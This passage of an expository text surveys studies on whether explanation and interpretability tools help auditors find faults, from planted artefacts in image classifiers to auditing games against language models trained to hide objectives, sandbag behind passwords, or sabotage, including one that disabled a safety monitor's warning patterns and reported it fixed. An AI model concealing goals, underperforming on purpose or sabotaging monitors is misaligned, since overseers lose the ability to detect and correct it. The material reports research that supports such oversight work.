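A faithful trace helps an audit only if the person reading it recognises the fault, which is easier for someone who already suspects it. An auditor who thinks the loan network penalises applicants from a district can change the district code and see a refused applicant's score rise. Without that suspicion, the auditor sees attributions for income, debt and district, and has to realise that district should not be among them.

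False alarms are also a bigger problem when the auditor is searching for an unknown fault than when checking a suspected one. Suppose a method flags a real shortcut 80% of the time and a harmless feature 20% of the time. If the auditor sees a 50% chance that the model relies on a suspected shortcut, a flag raises that to 80%. But if the auditor checks 100 features and only one is a shortcut, the method will flag about 20 harmless ones, so each flag has only about a 4% chance of being right.

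Single successes, such as the blue padding that Lapuschkin's team found in aeroplane photographs, don't show how often people miss a fault. To measure that, researchers plant a fault and ask people to look for it without telling them what it is.

### Artefacts planted in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and was 97% accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo without animals. The heatmaps from the 15 attribution methods they tested emphasised the background, though two methods did so only on the more lenient of two measures.

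They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With heatmaps from the plain gradient or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers of the model that relied on backgrounds said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

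Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. For a model trained on mislabelled images, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1, although its heatmaps looked much like those of a correctly trained model. When a model relies on a shortcut, testers rarely see wrong predictions that would warn them. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on predictions because they could recognise the dogs, and that people might use heatmaps more in an unfamiliar task.

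Their next study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separated known from unknown artefacts. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated

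spurious score = share of images from other classes that the model moves to class j when the artefact is added

where j is the class that had the artefact in training. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and models below 0.1 for every artefact counted as clean.

The researchers then measured how similar pairs of heatmaps looked. They treated 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag in a model that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray:

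| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, compared with the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspected tag if the auditor looks at images that contain it. The second shows that they also highlight the tag in a model that ignores it, a false alarm. The third covers an auditor who has not seen a tagged image. With guided backpropagation, the two models' heatmaps of untagged images looked much the same. They differed more with the other methods, but an untagged image has no tag to highlight, and an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison.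 The blurred background was even harder to detect. Heatmaps of the bone-age model scored only 0.13–0.21 against the correct map, even on blurred images.

The study also tested two other families of explanation. TCAV, which uses concept vectors, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular joints of the hand, the shortcut model's results were statistically indistinguishable from the clean model's. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. The other family ranks training images by their influence on an output. When the model relied on tags, more of the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray also had tags, but the auditor still had to choose a tagged X-ray first.

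Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings for the model that relied on a shortcut were:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
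| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received the warning and saw TCAV explanations rejected the model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the rating from 4 to 3. This difference was statistically significant, so the explanations created some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave a sound model a 3.

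*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective even when the artefact is unknown. It proposes a measure that can compare explanation methods of any type. The two positions are partly compatible, because a faulty model's explanations can differ measurably from a sound model's even when a person cannot tell from them what is wrong.

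### Clinicians and biased diagnostic models

The classifiers in those studies are old and small, and most of the participants were not experts in the task. Jabbour and colleagues tested people who were, in a randomised study published in 2023. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely three diseases were to be the cause. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones, and half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

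| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm to clinicians' accuracy. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points below their unaided accuracy.

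More recent clinical studies have mostly examined whether explanations improve decisions, not whether they expose a planted fault. In a three-stage study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model was a prototype network of the kind Rudin's group developed. Some sonographers found its explanations useful and others did not. In the doctoral thesis behind the study, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), Nicolson concluded that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they do not match the way users make decisions. Ten participants are too few to show much about how common this is, but the study suggests that an expert might reject a sound model because its reasoning is unfamiliar, as well as accept a faulty one.

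A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

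*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a more favourable result, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the model's output alone. It accepts that explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations, but argues that they can still help experts tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This benefit matters more in clinical practice than in an audit, because a radiologist can catch a wrong output for one patient without learning that the model relies on a shortcut.

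Warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used an invented disease and a biased AI system, warnings reduced how much of the system's bias people adopted. A warning gives people a reason to be suspicious, which they also needed before TCAV led them to reject a faulty classifier. Explanations can also make people less suspicious. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied how much persuasive material accompanied a biased model's explanations, and found that such material could lead people to support the model without justification.

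### A language model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment in which the auditors did not know what kind of fault they were looking for. Its target was a version of Claude that exploited flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human judgement. The researchers trained it in three stages, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe:

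1. The model read invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that end by recommending a film.
2. It learned to act on most of these biases, first by imitating sample answers and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers left a few biases out of this stage, and the model exploited those too, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
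3. It learned to hide this aim when questioned. Concealment fitted the aim, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The first three teams found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

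The successful teams used behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. Some autoencoder features were active when the model processed material related to its objective, even in response to innocuous questions. An auditor could look up what else activated those features and find the documents about reward models. A search of the training data could also find these documents directly.

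The result does not show how much each tool contributed, because all three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth had neither. The autoencoder was not independent evidence either. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Anthropic had trained it on the invented documents, so some of its features may have existed only because the data was available. In later tests on a similar model, Fraser-Taliente's team found that AI agents without the training data usually failed, even with a natural language autoencoder, which suggests that the data mattered a great deal.

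Marks and colleagues also studied ways to get round the concealment training by changing who seemed to be speaking. The training had taught only the assistant to conceal the biases, but a language model can also write the user's side of a conversation. When the model did this, it revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. The rate rose to 11.4% when the model completed a third-person passage about an assistant's strange behaviour. At the lower rate, an auditor has about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing answer in 100 attempts (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), but still has to recognise it among the others.

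Neither technique worked on the open replication, which Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B. After training against an automated questioner, this model almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner knew what it was. The researchers also examined a publicly available sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model recommended films unnecessarily, added pointless decimal places or exploited several other biases, and when it read the documents describing them. Because this feature connects behaviours that look unrelated, it could be a valuable clue. But the researchers already knew the objective, and in the original Llama model the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not run an auditing game to test whether an auditor would have understood the feature's significance.

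### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, and another tried to identify which were "sandbagging", or performing below their ability on tests. The two sandbaggers were Cedar, which imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The other three models were benign, but two of them had learned distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

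In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified only one model correctly. They rated each benign model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and wrote "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the auditors did not rely on them because they had no good way to validate them and the probes also responded to harmless double negatives.

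For the second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance on that test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors identified it. They also became less suspicious of one benign model. But they reversed their correct judgment of Oak and finished with two right out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would probably have caught Oak and cleared another benign model if the auditors had had time to use it on the relevant tests. It would not have removed every false alarm, because training also improved some benign models.

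One team and five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed. The models' creators had designed them to mislead auditors, which made them unusually hard to catch. But they may have been easier to catch in another way, since a model with a simple password may recover its abilities more readily than one that deliberately underperforms without having been designed to. In its summary, the AI Security Institute describes probes and sparse autoencoders as useful but fragile.

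### Overt saboteurs

Anthropic tested the opposite case, in which nobody had tried to hide the faults, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The company uses Claude models to write research code and monitor other AI systems, so a model that sabotaged the company could damage its safety work. The researchers took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems and trained three copies to sabotage the company. To do this, they instructed a model to commit sabotage, removed the instructions from the transcripts, and trained the copies on the rest. One copy was also given invented documents that provided a motive. The test also included two benign models.

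Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated behavioural testing, produced about 2,100 conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

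Working alone, the automated agent identified only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports on the other two models left the incidents out. The incidents also had little effect on average scores. If five conversations out of 2,100 scored 10 for sabotage and the rest scored 2, the average would rise by only about 0.02. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those with high scores for "bizarre behaviour", a category not tied to any particular fault.

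He also missed some evidence. When one saboteur was given the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside the usual assistant format, it continued with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors". The benign models made the game harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all of them. But the saboteurs sometimes attacked projects unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company, and leave subtle or concealed sabotage to future work.

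### Access, data and time

Bowman caught the saboteurs without an explanation method, while the auditors in the sandbagging game had probes available and still got four out of five answers wrong. Access to a model's internals is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a fault. The results differed partly because the sandbagging was better concealed. A saboteur that deletes a safety check leaves a record anyone can read, but Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of an honest but weaker model.

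Training data helped in a different way. An auditor can read what the fault is in a document that describes the planted biases, whereas a feature or a probe gives only a hint that the auditor has to interpret. This advantage may be smaller outside the laboratory, because Marks's team planted the objective by writing documents about it, and a fault that arose by accident might not be described anywhere in the data.

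More time would have helped the auditors in the sandbagging game mainly because they had found a method whose results they could check. They had already spent twice as long on transcripts, prompts and probes and had confidently reached wrong conclusions. In the other games, too, auditors could verify the decisive evidence, such as a training document or a record of sabotage, without trusting a trace.

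In all three games, the auditors also knew that someone might have planted a fault. Bowman and the sandbagging team even knew its type, so they had to find out only which models had it. The hidden-objective game was the only one in which auditors had to work out what the fault was, and it involved four teams and a single model. Automated auditors can repeat such searches many times, and Anthropic built the 56 models of AuditBench partly to compare the tools these auditors use.

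## Do internal tools add anything to questioning the model?

When an audit with internal tools succeeds, it may be because of the questions the auditors also asked the model. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers need a comparison group of auditors who have everything except the tool, including the same number of questions.

In the loan network, reading h2 shows that the district penalty shrinks as income rises. An auditor who already had the scores at an income of 3 could learn the same thing by submitting four more applications, one from each district at each of the incomes 2 and 4. White-box access therefore helps here only if reading h2 takes less effort than submitting those four applications.

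Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, because better questioning can pass for a benefit of the tool. They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of questions and answers so far, V is any explanation the model has given, and W is the tool's output. The conditional mutual information I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is 0 and no tool can improve the best possible prediction. A positive I makes a gain possible, but an auditor may still fail to achieve it.

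### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tools with ordinary chat on 56 test models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another responds to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

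Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess it. The researchers taught the behaviour with either 40,000 invented documents that described it or 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues report that after this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models to stop confessing, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by using KTO, a stricter method that also penalises answers that confess.

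An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
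| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In the first, text completion, the target continues a passage of plain text outside the chat format. In the second, the target writes what a user might say. In the third, prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the target's answer. These tools helped a great deal when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, but none helped when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The token limit covered only the investigator's own text, so part of this advantage comes from asking many more questions.

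The five white-box tools were activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models with the same milder training that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations.

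Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the easiest targets and 82.6% on document-trained models with the stricter training. The second result may reflect how those models were trained, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reveal that behaviour when it writes another document. On conversation-trained models with the stricter training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The black-box tools' lead therefore depends heavily on the results for document-trained models.

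Internal tools did help in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompt-generating tools did slightly better, at 15 each. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when that model wrote the user's turn, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

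### Evidence that investigators did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' outputs without the investigator, by asking another model that had been told the hidden behaviour whether each output was evidence of it. Some tools produced good evidence by this measure but did not help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Prefilling is meant to push the target away from its usual responses, but the investigator often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

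Other tools distracted the investigator. With Petri's results to read, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that rarely came up otherwise. Steering towards honesty often made targets claim misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. On the easiest targets, steering lowered the investigator's score by 11 points.

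The investigator also failed to interpret good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who already knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. It made a similar mistake with black-box evidence when Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and it took this for sycophancy.

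A low success rate in AuditBench therefore shows only that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could not turn a tool's output into a correct guess. The output may still have contained useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues say that help such as generated prompts may matter less as investigators become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

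Zhong and colleagues controlled how much an auditor could learn by questioning a model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden decision tree. A car-buying model, for example, saw ten facts about a car but based its decision on one to four of them. A third of the models learned only to give the decision. Another third also learned to give their true reasons, and the rest learned to give false reasons, citing facts the tree ignored.

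Every auditor saw the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them. Some also saw the output of one tool for those inputs, or the explanation the model gave when prompted with "because". GPT-5.1 then wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
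|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models' explanations were true, questioning the models worked best and no internal tool improved on it. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient and RelP, which uses relevance propagation, added about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any of the three conditions.

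The researchers' explanation is that most of these tools show what the task is about, not how the model decides. They used each tool to score the importance of each fact about a car, then calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which fact it was and how much on whether the hidden rule used it. Whether the rule used a fact explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for the gradient and only 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% depended on which fact it was.

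A tool that only reads activations can, like a probe, pick up facts that the model represents but does not use, whereas the gradient for a fact that does not affect the decision is 0. But circuit tracing does follow influences through a model, so this difference does not fully explain why circuit tracing failed.

A simple program did about as well as the gradient without using the model's internals. Given only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, it found trees that fitted the answers and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, slightly higher than the gradient in two of the three conditions. An auditor who knew the rule's form could therefore have gained about as much from a better analysis of the same answers as from the gradient.

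RelP was better at showing which facts mattered than at revealing the whole rule. When the models gave no explanations, RelP raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%, but predictions improved by less than 5 points because the auditor still had to work out the thresholds. Similarly, an auditor of the loan network could learn that income and district matter without learning that the penalty disappears at an income of 4. When the auditor had only three answers to work from, RelP's lead in prediction grew to about 10 points, so internal tools may be most useful when an auditor can ask only a few questions.

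The researchers had an AI agent try to improve the auditor, to see whether better use of the tools would help. The agent tested 78 versions in about 25 hours, and the best was only 1–2 points more accurate than RelP.

### Errors that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore studied naturally occurring behaviour with an automated procedure called CHIVE:

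1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". The researchers could therefore trace the mistake to the parameter names without looking inside the model.

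They then tested whether internal tools help predict such results. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
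|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. These researchers had little reason to want this result, because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three had helped develop natural language autoencoders.

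The tools changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt stressed that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that generate text and models that do not, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the new prompt would work.

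In another case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Opus had answered correctly without the descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions to find out why. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two in only 3 of the 479 cases (0.6%) where the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were more common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. Reading the descriptions also made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and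 rose from 74% to 81% for those that did not, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Questioning the model has limits too. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether removing a hint would change its answer, it almost always said yes, whether or not that was true. After training on tens of thousands of CHIVE results, it was about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which judged the same cases from outside. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The researchers therefore found no sign that a model uses private knowledge of its own workings when it answers questions about itself.

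### Replies on behalf of internal tools

The CHIVE test allowed only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because using them could have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. They also did not test gradient methods, the only internal tools that helped in Pando. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations to find causes, but it does not show whether other internal methods would do better.

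When people can try an edit, they don't need an internal tool to predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues use this prediction task as a substitute for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. They consider failure on the task a bad sign for those harder questions. A tool that fails could still help with part of them. To detect that a model represents a situation as a test, the tool only has to reveal a concept, whereas predicting an edit's effect also requires knowing what depends on that concept.

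Internal tools might become more useful if investigators had better support in using them. In AuditBench, text completion gave no benefit until it was used with generated prompts, which made it the best tool. Similar attempts with internal tools have not worked so far. Karvonen and colleagues rewrote their prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 try to improve them overnight, and still found no uplift. Barez and colleagues describe making internal tools useful to AI investigators as an open challenge.

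Natural language autoencoders did help in their developers' own benchmark, where AI investigators that had no access to the training data found the hidden objective more often with the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the tool for suggesting hypotheses. CHIVE tests a different skill, which is judging whether a given hypothesis is right.

Karvonen and colleagues respond that an auditor may not need a tool to suggest hypotheses. They wrote short descriptions of four behaviours that the autoencoder had helped to explain, including Claude's replies in Russian to English prompts, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. In every case, the first three guesses included the correct cause at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Someone also had to notice each behaviour first,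 and a tool that scans many conversations for oddities might help them do so.

The results may conflict because some faults were planted and others arose naturally. A model trained to hide a secret word often represents that word even when the conversation doesn't mention it, so an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. In a natural error such as Gemma's, the cause is already in the prompt, along with everything else the model is processing. The concept is easy to find, but the auditor still needs to know how the model used it.

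### How the training of test models affects the results

Even planted faults vary in how easy they are to find, depending on how researchers plant them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

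Quirks were hardest to find in models that had learned them by training on another model's outputs, a process called distillation. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. This may be because the artificial texts used to train the original models left traces of their unusual style, which the distilled models did not pick up because they never saw those texts.

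The best results also usually required comparing the model's activations with those of a version without the quirk, and auditors of the most capable models often have no suitable version. The experiments used models with only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. The results still show that a high score on one set of test models is weak evidence that a tool works.

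Training can also damage a test model in ways unrelated to the planted fault. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models in October. The quality of their chat had fallen to 85.7% of the original Gemma's. The naturalness of their written reasoning had fallen to 46.7%, where 100% means a judge cannot tell it from the original's. The judge could identify the damaged models' reasoning about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

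Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same hidden rules using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. This reversed much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may partly reflect the condition of the models. This is only a correlation, and in the team's own test models of clinical bias, similar correlations were positive for some biases and negative for others. For circuit tracing, the correlation was no longer significant when they left out one model, and they found no robust correlation for sparse autoencoders. The damage therefore gives little reason to discount Pando's negative results for those two tools.

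The re-test also showed that repeating an audit can give very different results. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP auditor five times on one model with a three-fact rule. It proposed a different rule nearly every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on average, 11.2% of the examples in AuditBench's stricter training against confession taught the model to write a user's message instead of an answer. Many of the affected models then invented user replies in the middle of a conversation. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments, so the success rates here differ from those they first published. The researchers had checked for the hidden behaviour from the start, but found this fault only when they searched the transcripts for behaviour they had not planted.

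## Can tracing expose demographic bias?

An auditor looking for demographic bias knows to test obvious attributes such as race, sex and age. But a model can treat groups differently without receiving any of these attributes, even when every step of its computation is a sensible way to predict what its developers trained it to predict.

### A proxy for ethnicity

The loan network receives only income, debt and a district code. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in district 1, and take applicants from both groups with an income of 3 and a debt of 1. They score 1 in district 1 and 4 in district 0, so the network refuses all of them in district 1 and none in district 0:

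refusal rate for group A = 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%

refusal rate for group B = 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%

These applicants are alike in income and debt, yet any attribution to ethnicity is 0. If an auditor added ethnicity as a fourth input, unconnected to the rest of the network, its gradient and Shapley value would both be 0. Both values would be faithful, because the network does not use ethnicity. The −3 for the district is also faithful, but it is evidence of ethnic bias only when the auditor combines it with census data.

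Other methods that work on the inputs have the same limit. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, proposed auditing with "flip points", inputs that lie exactly on the boundary between two decisions. The nearest flip point gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In the loan network, an applicant with a debt of 1 needs an income of 2 to get the loan in district 0 and 3.2 in district 1, so the district penalty is 1.2 in income. To study gender in a loan model, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest pairing each applicant with an otherwise identical one of the opposite gender. Nobody can make such a pair for ethnicity in the loan network, because ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

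It helps to separate three kinds of bias:

- Bias in the route means that the model uses a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, to reach its decision.
- Bias in the outcomes means that groups receive different decisions or suffer different error rates, whatever the cause.
- Bias in the target means that the quantity the model learned to predict is a poorer measure of what matters for one group than for another.

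Each can occur without the others. If half of each group lived in district 1, the network would still penalise the district, but it would refuse applicants with the same income and debt at the same rate in both groups. A network with no district input would still refuse more of group A if group A had lower incomes. If the bank recorded late payments as defaults only in district 1, a network that predicted the bank's records perfectly would still mispredict who repays.

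### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

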